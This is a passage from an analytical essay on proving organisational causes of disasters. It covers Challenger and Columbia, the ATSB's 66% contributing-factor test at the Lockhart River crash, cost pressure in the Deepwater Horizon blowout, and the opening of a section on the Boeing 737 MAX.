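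The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related complaint in the afterword he added to *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999). He argued that Vaughan had played down the accounts of Boisjoly and other critics, and wrote that "we miss a great deal when we substitute culture for power." In his version of the night, the engineers pounded tables and raised their voices, and managers told them to take off their engineering hats and put on their managerial ones. He noted that people who had since left the organisation described the night quite differently, and that much of the other evidence in Vaughan's book also pointed to the exercise of organisational power.

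Perrow seems to be right about the private discussion at Thiokol. Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation after shutting their engineers out of the decision. Without that reversal, Challenger would probably not have flown that morning, because people at the other sites were expecting a cancellation. But power explains much less about the years from 1977 to 1985, when the engineers were preparing the case for flying. It also doesn't explain why their objection was so easy to overrule. By January 1986, everyone on the call was working from an official finding that the joint was an acceptable risk, and the engineers needed data to overturn it. The two explanations are compatible if normalization left the engineers with a weak position and the managers then used their authority to override them.

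### Columbia

At the end of her book, Vaughan predicted another accident. She reasoned that NASA was short of money again, few of the leaders who had lived through the Challenger disaster remained, and new people in the same posts would face the same pressures. On 1 February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Foam had struck the shuttle on every mission, and NASA had repeatedly defined these strikes as an acceptable risk.

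This supports one part of her account. The anomaly affected a different component, and NASA's leadership had changed, yet engineers and managers had again come to treat a departure from the design as routine. Someone who blamed Challenger on the characters of a few managers in 1986 would have had no reason to expect this to happen again.

But Columbia was not an independent test of Vaughan's explanation. It happened at the same agency, so it cannot show whether the mechanism operates elsewhere, and the investigators already knew her work. Columbia Magazine reports that she was asked to sit on the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, and she writes that people regarded her as an expert because of her book. In *System Effects* she describes the board's conclusion that both accidents arose from the same three layers of NASA's system, one of which was the normalization of deviance in everyday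 decisions. The board examined new evidence, so its agreement with her carries some weight, but less than if the investigators had identified the same mechanism without her.

Vaughan's prediction was also vague, since she named neither a date nor a component. At Feynman's odds of 1 in 100 per flight, forty flights have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one loss, whatever the engineers believe about the risk. Even if Vaughan's account had made a second accident certain within forty flights, that accident alone would favour her account by only three to one over the simpler explanation that the shuttle was dangerous.

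Columbia also differed from Challenger in its details. Before Challenger, engineers supported each launch with quantitative analysis and followed the procedures closely, and Vaughan's mechanism depends on the reassurance this gave them. With Columbia, by her own description, NASA accepted the foam strikes without a proper hazard analysis. After the last strike, managers turned down engineers' request for images of the wing and decided, without adequate data, that the damage would need only a repair after landing. Vaughan can attribute that refusal to years of normalised foam strikes, but Perrow could just as easily attribute it to managerial power. A stricter test of her account would need a failure at another organisation, with records from before the event and investigators who had written down in advance what they would expect under each explanation.

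## The Lockhart River air crash and the proof of organisational factors

A permanent investigating agency can decide before an accident happens how much evidence each causal link will need, whereas Vaughan had to decide this for herself in her account of Challenger. In 2004 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the government body that investigates air, sea and rail accidents, began to develop a standard procedure for deciding whether something contributed to an accident, including conditions inside companies and regulators. According to *Defensible Analysis* (Rosenkrans, 2008), the procedure's first major use was in the investigation of a 2005 airliner crash in Queensland. The ATSB criticised the aviation regulator in its report, and the regulator's lawyers then attacked the procedure at the inquest.

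### The crash and the findings

On 7 May 2005 a Fairchild Metro 23, a small twin-engined airliner, hit a forested ridge 11 km north-west of Lockhart River aerodrome, killing both pilots and all 13 passengers. Transair was operating the flight from Bamaga to Cairns, with a stop at Lockhart River. In *Collision with terrain, Fairchild Metro 23, VH-TFU, 11km north-west of Lockhart River* (2007), the ATSB concluded that the crew had almost certainly flown a working aircraft into the ground, probably without realising how close they were to it.

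The investigators had no usable cockpit voice recording and no witnesses, and the impact and fire had destroyed the aircraft. The flight data recorder survived and showed that the engines and controls were working normally and that the aircraft was on the correct track but descending too fast and too low. The investigators had to infer why it had descended that way.

A dozen investigators worked on the Lockhart River crash for nearly two years, the ATSB (2007) said when it released the 500-page report. FlightGlobal counted 19 contributing factors involving the crew, the airline and the regulator.

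The crew had chosen a satellite-guided approach, which gave them lateral guidance but left them to manage their own descent. The copilot, who was 21, had no endorsement for that type of approach, and both pilots knew it. They could have used a radio beacon approach that both were qualified to fly. The captain, who was very likely at the controls, descended faster than Transair's manual allowed and went below the minimum safe altitude for that part of the approach. The ATSB thought the crew's workload was very high and that the pilots had probably lost track of their position.

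The ATSB found that Transair had superficial training, weak supervision of its Cairns base and vague procedures for instrument approaches. New pilots had no structured training in crew resource management, which teaches pilots to share work and challenge each other's decisions. The chief pilot was also the managing director and the main training and checking pilot, and he regularly flew for an associated company in Papua New Guinea.

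The regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), had not given its inspectors enough guidance on how to evaluate an airline's management. It also had not required a structured risk assessment when an airline applied to add a route.

Much of the evidence about Transair came from before the crash, so hindsight could not have altered it. *Inquest into the Aircraft Crash at Lockhart River* (2007), by Queensland's State Coroner, Michael Barnes, describes a meeting in January 2000 at which CASA officers raised the concern that the chief pilot was "stretched a bit thin". Transair's manual required a course in crew resource management every fifteen months, and the chief pilot admitted that the company had not provided it. He visited Cairns about every three months but did not watch routine flights there. A contractor who checked pilots for Transair was never told to review the Cairns operation.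 Proving these failings was much easier than proving that any of them had affected the flight.

### Existence, influence and importance

ATSB investigators work backwards from the accident through five levels: the events themselves, what individuals did, the local conditions they faced, the controls meant to limit risk, and the organisational influences on those controls. The bureau adapted these levels from a model by the psychologist James Reason. At each level, investigators use standard questions to help them list possible factors, then test each one.

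The test for existence is whether the event or condition was really present. The missing training course at Transair easily meets this test, given the manual and the chief pilot's admission.

The test for influence asks whether it made a difference. According to Rosenkrans, investigators must consider the factor's timing, location and size, whether it has had such an effect before, and what might have strengthened or weakened it. They must also list the assumptions that the claim requires and any alternative explanations. The standard they apply comes from the bureau's definition of a contributing factor, which the ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* gives in its current form. A safety factor is an event or condition that increases risk. It is a contributing factor if, without it, at least one of the following would have been true:

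- the accident would probably not have happened;
- its harmful consequences would probably not have happened or been as serious;
- another contributing factor would probably not have occurred or existed.

This adds a stated level of confidence to the counterfactual test. The ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008) defined "probably" as a likelihood of more than 66%, a figure borrowed from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The current wording is 66% or more. The bureau places this standard between the two main legal ones, the balance of probabilities (more than 50%) and proof beyond reasonable doubt. It also warns that choosing the right expression almost always depends on judgement rather than measurement.

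The requirement that a factor increase risk excludes some counterfactuals that are true but useless. In one of the ATSB's examples, a driver arrives late for work, so his train leaves late and collides with a bus at a level crossing. The collision would not have happened if he had been punctual, but running late doesn't make such a collision more likely. The bureau also requires a meaningful relationship between the factor and the accident. If a crew takes off in a crosswind above the company's limit and hits equipment that maintenance workers left on the runway, the decision to take off increased risk, and the collision would not have happened without it. But the wind had nothing to do with the collision, so the ATSB would not count the decision as a contributing factor.

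Investigators apply the test for importance last, and can use it to report a factor that has not passed the test for influence. At Lockhart River, the ATSB reported that the design of the approach charts could confuse pilots, although it could not show that the charts had confused the pilots on this flight. The bureau now calls such a finding an "other factor that increased risk". The category includes factors that probably made no difference and factors with too little evidence to decide, so one of them may still have contributed. If the factor is a characteristic of an organisation or system that could affect future operations, and the risk is high enough, the ATSB also calls it a "safety issue".

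The ATSB adopted the 66% standard after trying a stricter one. Before 1983, its predecessor gave a single cause for each accident. After a tribunal criticised it for naming only a pilot's action, it began listing "significant factors", but investigators generally included a factor only if they were certain or nearly certain of its role. The lists therefore consisted mostly of technical faults and pilots' actions, and rarely included organisational factors. Requiring near-certainty will usually have this effect, because recorders and wreckage provide good evidence about the last few minutes of a flight, while the effect of a training programme on a pilot's decision leaves few physical traces.

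### Three links at 70%

Under the last part of the definition, a factor counts if it probably produced another factor that has already qualified. Investigators don't have to connect it directly to the accident. The ATSB calls this the link-by-link approach. Inquiries into responsibility, by contrast, generally judge each factor by its relationship to the accident itself.

The 2008 report illustrates the difference with a shift roster and a ship that runs aground. Suppose investigators are 70% confident that, on a different roster, the officer on watch would not have been exhausted. They are 70% confident that a rested officer would have made a turn that he missed, and 70% confident that the turn would have kept the ship clear of the rocks. Every link passes the 66% test, so the roster is a contributing factor. But all three links must hold for the roster to have caused the grounding, and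 the chance of that is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%.

The ATSB's current scale describes any probability of 33% or below as "unlikely". The probability that a different roster would have saved the ship is only just above 33%, even though every step towards that conclusion was "probable". For a chain of three equally strong steps to reach 66%, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

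This calculation assumes that each figure is conditional on the previous link being true, and that the roster could not have caused the grounding by any other route. Changing either assumption can alter the result considerably. If the main doubt concerns the first link, and the other two are each 90% likely once it holds, the chain has a probability of 57%. The probability that the roster caused the grounding also rises to 57% if there was a second, independent 34% route, such as leaving the bridge without a lookout. The 34% figure therefore illustrates how doubt accumulates, and it would be wrong to apply it to every organisational finding three links from the accident.

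The ATSB accepts that a factor's connection to the accident generally weakens as investigators move further back, but replies that a "contributing" factor helps explain how the accident developed, not only its final event. It argues that the rule helps investigators find more hazards in distant parts of the system, gives the industry a fuller account to learn from, and makes the findings less likely to resemble a legal judgement of blame, so organisations are more willing to act on them. It also points out that, for factors close to the accident, its 66% threshold is stricter than the 50% that coroners and civil courts use.

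This is a good defence of the rule as a way to prevent accidents. A roster that exhausts officers is worth changing even if there is only a one-in-three chance that it caused this grounding, because it will exhaust officers on other ships. But the rule cannot establish that an organisational condition caused a particular accident, and many readers will assume that a list of contributing factors does establish this. The ATSB could avoid this misunderstanding by stating its confidence in the whole chain as well as in each link. The hope that organisations would not treat its findings as blame also proved optimistic at Lockhart River.

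### The regulator's objections

CASA's lawyers devoted ten pages of their submissions to the inquest to the ATSB's methods and impartiality. They argued that 66% was too low a threshold and that the framework was biased towards concluding that organisations had contributed, which encouraged speculative attempts to connect CASA to the crash. CASA's view was that only the pilots were responsible.

The ATSB's lead investigator gave them some support. He acknowledged the model's assumption that events and individual actions alone could never adequately explain an accident. But he also testified that investigators only had to consider organisational influences, and would not give them prominence if they found none. Barnes accepted this and rejected the charge of bias. He did not believe that requiring investigators to ask a question would override their professional judgement.

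The findings support him. The ATSB decided that several organisational failings had not contributed to the crash, including Transair's flawed system of proficiency checks and the poor usability of its manual. It also found that CASA had sometimes departed from its own policies when it oversaw Transair, but did not count this as a contributing factor, as an agency determined to implicate the regulator could have done. However, one report is a small sample, and a model in which individual actions are never enough to explain an accident could still influence which explanations investigators look for. Counting how often ATSB investigators consider an organisational factor and reject it would be a better check for bias.

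Barnes thought it misconceived to apply a figure as precise as the 66% threshold to human behaviour, and he saw no good reason to require the same certainty for every possible cause. Australian courts follow a principle from the 1938 case Briginshaw v Briginshaw, under which a more serious or less likely allegation needs stronger evidence. The ATSB replied in 2008 that it used this principle to some extent but saw little benefit in applying it more widely.

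The principle combines two considerations that are best kept separate. An event's inherent unlikelihood is its prior probability, which any investigator should take into account. The seriousness of an allegation affects how much harm a mistaken finding would do, which matters greatly to a court deciding guilt, but it does not make the allegation less likely to be true. On precision, the ATSB could reasonably answer that "probably" without a number would leave readers to guess how confident it was.

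Rosenkrans reports that a government review later in 2007 agreed with the coroner that most of the criticism was unwarranted.

### Two standards, different answers

Barnes broadly agreed with the ATSB, but on some points he asked whether a change would have prevented the crash, and so reached weaker conclusions. The ATSB had listed the lack of training in crew resource management as a contributing factor. Barnes recommended making this training compulsory, but he could not conclude that it would have prevented the crew's fatal decisions. He also found that CASA's managers had given their staff too little guidance, but he did not find that CASA could reasonably have prevented the crash. These conclusions are compatible with the ATSB's, because poor guidance could probably have led to poor inspections even if it was only loosely connected to the captain's descent.

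New evidence about that descent also emerged at the inquest. The ATSB's report had favoured the explanation that the pilots were following the approach but misjudged their position, thought they were too high and descended faster to correct it. The new evidence was a transcript of the same captain's testimony at a 2004 inquest into another crash. He had described flying between thunderstorms by aiming for a patch of light, and said that once you have made that decision the only thing to do is "keep going straight ahead". The ATSB's lead investigator returned to the witness box and agreed it was now more likely that the captain had seen the ground through a gap in the cloud, abandoned the approach and dived towards the ground, then carried on after losing sight of it.

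The pilots were mistaken about their position under both explanations, but which explanation is right affects how much the earlier causes matter. If the captain deliberately abandoned a satellite approach, his training in such approaches matters less and supervision matters more. Barnes found nothing wrong with that training. Investigators had compared thirty flights by the same aircraft and found that it flew an average of 15 knots faster at both 1,000 and 500 feet above the aerodrome when this captain was in command than when other pilots were. One former copilot had seen him disable the ground proximity warning system on several approaches. Someone who regularly observed flights from Cairns would have had a good chance of noticing this behaviour.

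The most convincing organisational explanation of the crash is that Transair failed to notice the captain's habits and then paired him with someone unlikely to restrain him. This explanation depends partly on the captain's character, and a sceptic could still attribute the crash to that alone. Transair's other pilots worked under the same chief pilot with the same manual, and Barnes was satisfied only that this captain had failed to follow proper descent and approach practices, although he suspected that others had too. Weak supervision cannot by itself explain the difference between them. But the captain also behaved differently with different colleagues. He slowed down when a copilot he respected asked him to, and his copilot on the day of the crash was quiet, inexperienced and untrained for the approach.

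### Pressure and cost

None of this shows that commercial pressure caused the crash. Barnes found no evidence that Transair pressed its pilots to use unapproved procedures or to land when it was unsafe. A colleague said the captain disliked running late and would sometimes pick the quickest approach. This is weak evidence of schedule pressure and may only reflect his temperament. An investigator can therefore prove that an organisation contributed to an accident without showing that competition or incentives did.

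Cost did influence when one piece of safety equipment became compulsory. This equipment, a terrain awareness and warning system, shows nearby high ground on a screen and gives earlier warnings than the older system on the Metro. The ATSB concluded that the accident would probably not have happened if the aircraft had carried one. In 1999 CASA had announced that airlines could either install the older system that year or fit the newer one by January 2001. It later made the newer system compulsory, but only from July 2005, less than two months after the crash. One stated purpose of the later date was to save money for operators of older aircraft.

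In the proposed chain, concern about airlines' costs led to the later deadline, which led to the missing equipment, which led to the crash. The last link passed the ATSB's test, although CASA objected that a crew who might have ignored the older system's alerts could have ignored the new ones too. The evidence for the first link is mixed. Barnes found that technical, logistical and commercial reasons had all contributed, but he could not tell which had mattered most. The middle link may be the weakest, because the 1999 plan allowed an airline to comply by installing the older system, which the Metro had. Even if CASA had kept to that plan, the aircraft might have flown without the newer equipment.

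### A decisive act or a diffuse culture

Accident reports have long alternated between blaming one person's decision and describing a whole system. In *An Accident of History*, the historian of science Peter Galison examines this pattern in reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). He argues that investigators can always find more conditions without which an accident would not have happened, so responsibility spreads over many people and organisations. But they also look for a single action, faulty part or broken procedure that seems sufficient to explain the crash. Galison thinks this tension cannot be resolved.

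His main example is Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed into a bridge in Washington in a snowstorm in 1982. The NTSB established the physical causes by experiment. Ice had probably blocked a pressure sensor, so the main thrust gauge showed 2.04 instead of about 1.70. Boeing engineers confirmed the effect by taping over the same sensor on a similar aircraft. In a simulator, neither the low thrust nor the ice on the wings was fatal alone, but together they reproduced the crash.

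Nobody could do the same for the human causes. The investigators traced several of them further back, for instance to a non-standard nozzle on a de-icing truck that had left the fluid with 18% glycol instead of the intended 30%. Yet the report placed immediate responsibility on the captain, partly because he had not abandoned the take-off when the first officer questioned the instruments. The NTSB quoted the airline's manual, which gave the captain alone the power to decide this. Galison points out that the manual discussed abandoning a take-off only for the failure of a single engine. Pilots detect such a failure by comparing the two engines' gauges, and on Flight 90 the gauges matched.

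He also questions the popular view that the first officer was too timid to insist. The first officer's words included "that's not right", "maybe it is" and "I don't know". Instructors in crew resource management interpreted these words as a failure to speak up, while an experienced airline pilot thought the two people were trying to work out what was happening. Even a transcript can leave people's reasoning open to dispute, and the Lockhart River investigators did not have one.

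Galison is right that no amount of evidence will reduce a list of necessary conditions to a single one. But some of the instability comes from using one report both to explain an accident and to assign responsibility for it. The ATSB avoids part of the problem by refusing to rank contributing factors, since readers might take a ranking as a division of blame. Barnes gave the captain primary responsibility and then examined Transair and CASA separately. Neither had to choose between the captain and the company as the cause of the crash.

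"Safety culture" is a particularly vague way of blaming the company. The term dates from the investigation of the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident and refers roughly to how far people at every level of an organisation value safety and act accordingly. *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), by Barry Strauch, an NTSB employee writing in a personal capacity, found no agreed definition and few studies connecting safety culture to the safe operation of complex systems. Some results are encouraging. At American nuclear plants, for example, better scores on staff questionnaires correlated moderately with fewer unplanned shutdowns and other safety problems. But when Stian Antonsen compared questionnaires from before and after an accident on an offshore platform, the earlier answers gave no sign of the problems that the investigation uncovered. Workers had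 reported following procedures far more closely than they did.

Strauch therefore recommends that investigators examine what a company did and decided, identify its errors, and explain how each could have led to the accident. They can then draw inferences about its culture. This order matters because an investigator who infers a bad culture from a crash, and then uses that culture to explain the crash, has added no evidence. The claim that Transair had a poor safety culture is hard to test, but investigators can use rosters, flight data and witnesses to help establish whether its chief pilot ever sent an independent checker to Cairns, and whether a checker would have reported how the captain flew.

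## The Deepwater Horizon blowout

The coroner in the Lockhart River case found very little commercial pressure on the pilots, but BP was clearly under such pressure at the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, and investigators have argued about what effect it had. BP was drilling the well from the Deepwater Horizon, a floating rig it hired with a crew from Transocean. By 9 April 2010, BP was $60 million (60–70%) over budget and 54 days behind schedule, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014). Each further day cost BP about another $1 million. It also needed the rig elsewhere, and risked losing the lease on a later well unless drilling there began by 16 May. On the evening of 20 April, oil and gas rushed up the Macondo well and exploded. Eleven men died, the rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the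 Gulf for 87 days.

### How BP tried to seal the well

Drillers hold back the oil and gas in the rock by filling the well with mud, a dense fluid whose weight presses against them. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well and can rush uncontrolled to the surface, which is called a blowout. If it is too heavy, the rock cracks and the mud drains away. Early in April the rock at the bottom of Macondo cracked, and BP's engineers realised that only a very narrow range of mud weights would avoid both problems. They drilled another 100 feet to get through the main oil-bearing layer, then stopped at 18,360 feet, well short of the planned 20,200.

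The crew then had to seal the well so that a cheaper rig could finish it later. They lowered a steel tube called the casing, and the contractor Halliburton pumped cement down it and up into the gap between the steel and the rock. BP fitted the casing with six centralizers, which hold it in the middle of the hole so that the cement spreads evenly, although Halliburton's computer model indicated that more were needed. BP also sent home the technicians who were waiting to run a cement bond log, a test that uses sound to check the cement around the casing.

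That left only the negative pressure test to check the cement at the bottom. In this test the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether it rises again. The pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch instead of staying at zero. A second pipe, the kill line, showed no pressure, and BP's supervisors on the rig accepted that reading. To keep the mud apart from the seawater that would replace it, the crew had pumped in a fluid called a spacer, made from leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock. The court found that this thick mixture had probably clogged the kill line, which would have made its reading false. At about 8 p.m. the crew began to replace more of the mud with seawater, which was too light to hold back the oil and gas.

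### The chief counsel, the Commission and the court

On 8 November 2010 Fred Bartlit, chief counsel of the presidential commission on the spill, told a public hearing that his team had not found one case in which "a human being made a conscious decision to favor dollars over safety", as UPI (2010) reported. He had just told the hearing that a rig cost a company like BP about $1.5 million a day, according to Facing South's *Oil spill commission's missing document adds insight to Gulf investigation* (2010). The Musings of a Passing Stranger blog post *Money did not trump safety* (2010) quotes an Associated Press report in which he narrowed his claim to the rig that night. He said that money "enters in" at such prices, but that people did not "sell safety down the river for dollars on the rig that night".

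The last few words exclude most of the decisions in dispute. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the January 2011 final report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, listed nine decisions that increased the risk. Staff on shore made seven of them. The Commission judged that there was a less risky alternative to all nine, that seven of the nine choices saved time, and that the effect of the other two on time was unclear.

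This table is compatible with Bartlit's statement, although Mother Jones (2011) contrasted the two. The Commission had established that the choices saved time, but in a footnote on the same page it wrote that it could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a riskier option because it cost less. The federal offshore regulator went a little further that September. According to The Journalist's Resource, it named BP's "cost or time saving decisions without considering contingencies and mitigation" as contributing causes, though this wording does not describe what anyone was thinking either.

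Judge Carl Barbier did rule on motive in 2014, when he had to decide whether BP had been grossly negligent, which would raise its maximum penalty under the Clean Water Act. He listed eight negligent acts by BP that had caused the blowout and called three of them profit-driven: drilling the last 100 feet, skipping the cement bond log and improvising the spacer. He later refused BP's request to reconsider (Burr & Forman, *Judge Barbier Denies BP Attempt to Limit Clean Water Act Fines*).

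| Decision | National Commission on time | District Court on motive |
|---|---|---|
| Using only six centralizers | Saved time | Fear that the others would come loose and jam the casing |
| Skipping the cement bond log | Saved time | Mainly to save time and money |
| Making the spacer from leftovers | Saved time | To save time and money |
| Accepting the pressure test | Saved time | Not among the acts called profit-driven |
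| Drilling the last 100 feet | Not listed | Profit |
| Running one continuous casing to the seabed | Not listed | Cost was one of several factors |

Barbier and Bartlit answered different questions. Bartlit was looking for a person who had knowingly traded safety for money, whereas Barbier attributed motives to BP as a company. Cost can drive a company's decision even if each engineer involved thought the cheaper option was safe enough. Their findings come closer to conflicting where Barbier found that the negligent acts, taken together, showed "a conscious disregard of known risks". But he based that finding on all eight acts, five of which he did not attribute to profit.

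His three findings on motive differ in strength. The one about the last 100 feet adds little, because companies drill oil wells for profit, and a prudent decision would have had the same motive. The extra drilling also took time, and BP then gave up its deeper targets because, in the words of its geological coordinator, going on had become "a well integrity and safety issue". The Commission said the 100 feet was drilled "cautiously", while an expert witness for the US government called the decision one of the most dangerous he had seen in 20 years.

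Barbier inferred BP's motive for skipping the cement bond log from the fact that the technicians and their equipment were already on the rig. A BP manager estimated that the log would have taken 10–12 hours and cost a little over $500,000, less than 1% of the overrun. But BP's engineers had written a decision tree beforehand. Its main criterion for running the log was whether mud or cement had drained into the rock during the cement job, and none had. Barbier held that a prudent company would have run the log regardless of the tree. That is a good reason to call the decision negligent, but BP may still have skipped the log because its engineers were following the tree. To decide between the two explanations, an investigator would need to check drafts of the tree for signs that cost had influenced it.

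The finding on the spacer is much better supported. Barbier relied partly on an expert hired by Halliburton, BP's opponent on many points, but the Commission had independently reached the same conclusion, that BP used the leftover material as spacer to avoid shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. BP believed it could legally dump the material at sea once the crew had used it in the well.

### What the table can prove

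Seven of the nine decisions in the Commission's table saved time, but this is weaker evidence of cost pressure than it appears, because the Commission chose the decisions partly on that basis. The table's heading describes them as examples of decisions that increased risk "while potentially saving time".

A fuller list of risky choices would include some that saved no time or money. BP had the cement pumped at four barrels a minute or less, although a faster flow clears mud from the gap more efficiently and would have finished the job sooner. The engineers chose the slow rate because they feared cracking the rock again, which John Guide, the leader of BP's well team, later called "the No. 1 risk". For the same reason, they used so little cement, lightened it with nitrogen bubbles, and flushed only about 350 barrels of mud through the well beforehand, when a full cleaning needed 2,760. The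 short flush did save time, so anyone counting only time-saving choices would attribute it to haste. The fear of cracking the rock and the wish to save time overlap, since BP had just spent five days treating cracked rock at about $1 million a day. But a team trying only to save time would have pumped the cement faster.

Ordinary drilling practice could also produce a run of time-saving choices. Every operator pays for rigs by the day, so over the years the whole industry will have dropped steps that seem to add little. Separating this explanation from the pressure at Macondo requires looking at wells that didn't blow out. BP's chief executive estimated that the company was drilling about 20 deepwater wells at the time, of which at most five were in its higher-risk group. If teams that were on schedule skipped the cement bond log as often as teams that were late, the delay at Macondo would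 explain little about that decision.

The National Commission gives some idea of what such a comparison would find. Many companies don't run a cement log until a later rig completes the well. Setting a cement plug in seawater, as BP planned, is not unusual either, although BP offered no example of anyone setting one so deep. But none of the drilling experts and practitioners who testified in court had ever known anyone to use leftover plugging material as a spacer.

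Suppose that 95% of teams under heavy cost pressure would skip the log after a cement job that seemed to go well, and that 75% of other teams would too. By the odds formula, skipping it then raises the probability of heavy cost pressure from 50% to only 56%. If 5% of the pressured teams would improvise such a spacer, but only 0.5% of the others would, using it raises the probability from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, and the second pair is especially uncertain, because a team well within its budget might also have wanted to avoid a disposal bill. The spacer is therefore better evidence that BP wanted to save money than that the overrun was the reason.

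A record of the options that a team considered and rejected can show motive more directly. BP's engineers debated at length whether to run one continuous casing or a shorter one hung lower in the well. They switched to the shorter one when a computer model suggested that the continuous one would be hard to cement, then switched back after a BP specialist corrected the model's inputs. The continuous casing was cheaper, so without this record the choice would have looked like another attempt to save money. Barbier read the record and rejected the claim that cost was the main reason for the choice.

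The record on the centralizers is more ambiguous. On 15 April, while Guide was out of the office, the engineering team leader Gregory Walz got a senior manager's permission to fly 15 more to the rig. Guide objected the next day, and his view prevailed. He wrote that they were the wrong design, that their loose parts could come off in the well, and that "it will take 10 hrs to install them". He had distrusted that design before, so he might well have refused the centralizers even if they took no time to install. In any case, Barbier found that using only six did not cause the cement to fail.

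Another engineer, Brett Cocales, supported Guide in an email that critics often quote: "But, who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". In the next sentence he explained that he would rather have to "squeeze", which means to repair bad cement afterwards, than have the casing stick halfway down. He was comparing two repairs, but bad cement could be repaired only if somebody detected it in time. BP then skipped the log, and its supervisors misread the pressure test.

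That misreading was the worst error of the day, and neither body could show that money caused it. The supervisors spent three hours on the test and ran it a second way when the first results looked wrong. People who only wanted to finish would not have done that. The Commission thought the supervisors had assumed from the start that the well was sealed and had looked for explanations until they convinced themselves. In a similar incident four months earlier, the crew of a Transocean rig in the North Sea trusted a barrier that had passed the same kind of test. The barrier failed, and they closed the well just in time.

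The Commission also believed that nobody on the rig had asked the engineers on shore about the odd readings, and that a call might have prevented the blowout. The trial produced evidence of such a call. At about 9 p.m. Mark Hafle, a senior BP engineer in Houston, told the supervisor Don Vidrine that the test could not count as a success because the pressure readings conflicted. They had about 36 minutes left before the oil and gas passed the safety valves on the seabed. Vidrine ordered the work to continue, and Hafle did not pursue the matter. Barbier called Hafle's failure to act "inexplicable".

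Another test would have cost very little, but a failed one could have meant many days of repairs, which would have given everyone involved a reason to hope for a pass. Cost pressure may therefore have made the supervisors more willing to trust the kill line reading, but the evidence fits simple overconfidence about as well.

### Bonuses and reporting lines

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins explains how pressure of this kind could affect people who are not amoral calculators and make no conscious trade. *Disastrous Decisions*, his book on the blowout, asks why people made the errors that other investigators had listed. According to a review published by SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, one of his main answers is BP's decentralised structure, in which engineers reported to "assets", the business units that ran its wells and fields, instead of to senior engineers. His account also includes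 bonuses that rewarded speed and low cost. Engineers therefore depended on managers who were themselves judged on speed and cost. When a quicker method seems probably safe, an engineer in this position has reasons to accept it and few reasons to spend a week trying to prove it unsafe.

The link between pay and cost-cutting at BP is well documented. According to EHS Today (2011), an investigation panel found that BP judged its drilling staff partly on whether they delivered a well for less than the authorised cost, and had no comparable measure for occupational safety. BP employees confirmed this in testimony. The Chemical Safety Board (2016) also criticised BP's performance plans for lacking measures of process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and major leaks. The London Review of Books' *How fast can he cook a chicken* summarises an account by the writer Tom Bergin, who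 traces the arrangement to a reorganisation under BP's former chief executive John Browne. Managers signed short-term contracts for high production at low cost, and those who met them won promotions and bonuses.

These rules applied well beyond Macondo, so they cannot by themselves explain why this well blew out. It is also unclear how strongly they affected the last two weeks. A team 60–70% over budget had presumably already missed its target, so the bonus would still have encouraged it to save half a million dollars only if BP had raised the authorised sum or reduced the reward gradually as costs rose.

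The evidence on reporting lines is mixed. In the dispute over centralizers, the leader of the well team overruled an engineering manager, as Hopkins's account would predict. But BP had reorganised its engineers early in 2010. Bartlit Beck's *Presidential Oil Spill Commission Releases Report from Chief Counsel, Fred Bartlit* quotes an email in which the well team leader complained to his supervisor of a "huge level of paranoia from engineering leadership" and asked, "What is my authority?" The email shows that he did not feel in control of the engineers. It fits better with a rival structural cause, that nobody was sure who decided what. The plan for sealing the well also changed on 14, 16 and 20 April without formal review, and the supervisors on the rig first saw the final version on the day they had to carry it out. The Commission itself concluded that management had failed, and confused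 managers can approve risky shortcuts even when money is plentiful.

The link between the pay rules and an engineer's judgement on a particular day is the least documented. One of the few documents to mention pressure on a technical decision concerns an earlier incident. On 8 March, oil or gas entered the well while BP was drilling fast, and the crew shut the well in safely. Afterwards a BP geologist wrote that he could not see the team learning from this, given "the real push to make hole and skip the contingency liner". He is more believable because he was complaining about his own colleagues. His email shows that some staff felt the pressure and thought it was distorting decisions, but not that it affected the men who chose the spacer or accepted the pressure test six weeks later.

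Competition is an even more remote possible cause. The Deepwater Horizon Study Group's *Final Report on the Investigation of the Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by specialists in catastrophic risk, linked BP's decisions to its management's desire to "close the competitive gap" with other oil companies. That desire may explain why BP rewarded low costs. To connect competition to the blowout, an investigator would have to show that BP would have paid its drilling teams differently if its competitors had been weaker, and that those teams would then have paid to dispose of the leftover material instead of pumping it into the well.

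## The Boeing 737 MAX

At BP, few documents connected competition with other oil companies to anything the drilling team did. The records on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner are much better. They include a contract whose financial terms depended on a regulator's decision about pilot training, and the minutes of a meeting where Boeing employees discussed how to influence that decision.

The MAX is the latest version of an aircraft that regulators first approved in 1967. A Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The MAX had larger engines than the previous model, the 737 NG, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushed the nose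 down automatically in certain conditions. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

Much of the public evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff spent 18 months on it, held two dozen interviews and obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and others. The staff harshly criticised both Boeing and the FAA, and they chose which emails to quote. But most of the emails about MCAS and training were written before the crashes, so hindsight could have affected which ones the staff quoted but not how they were worded.

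### From Airbus to the flight manual

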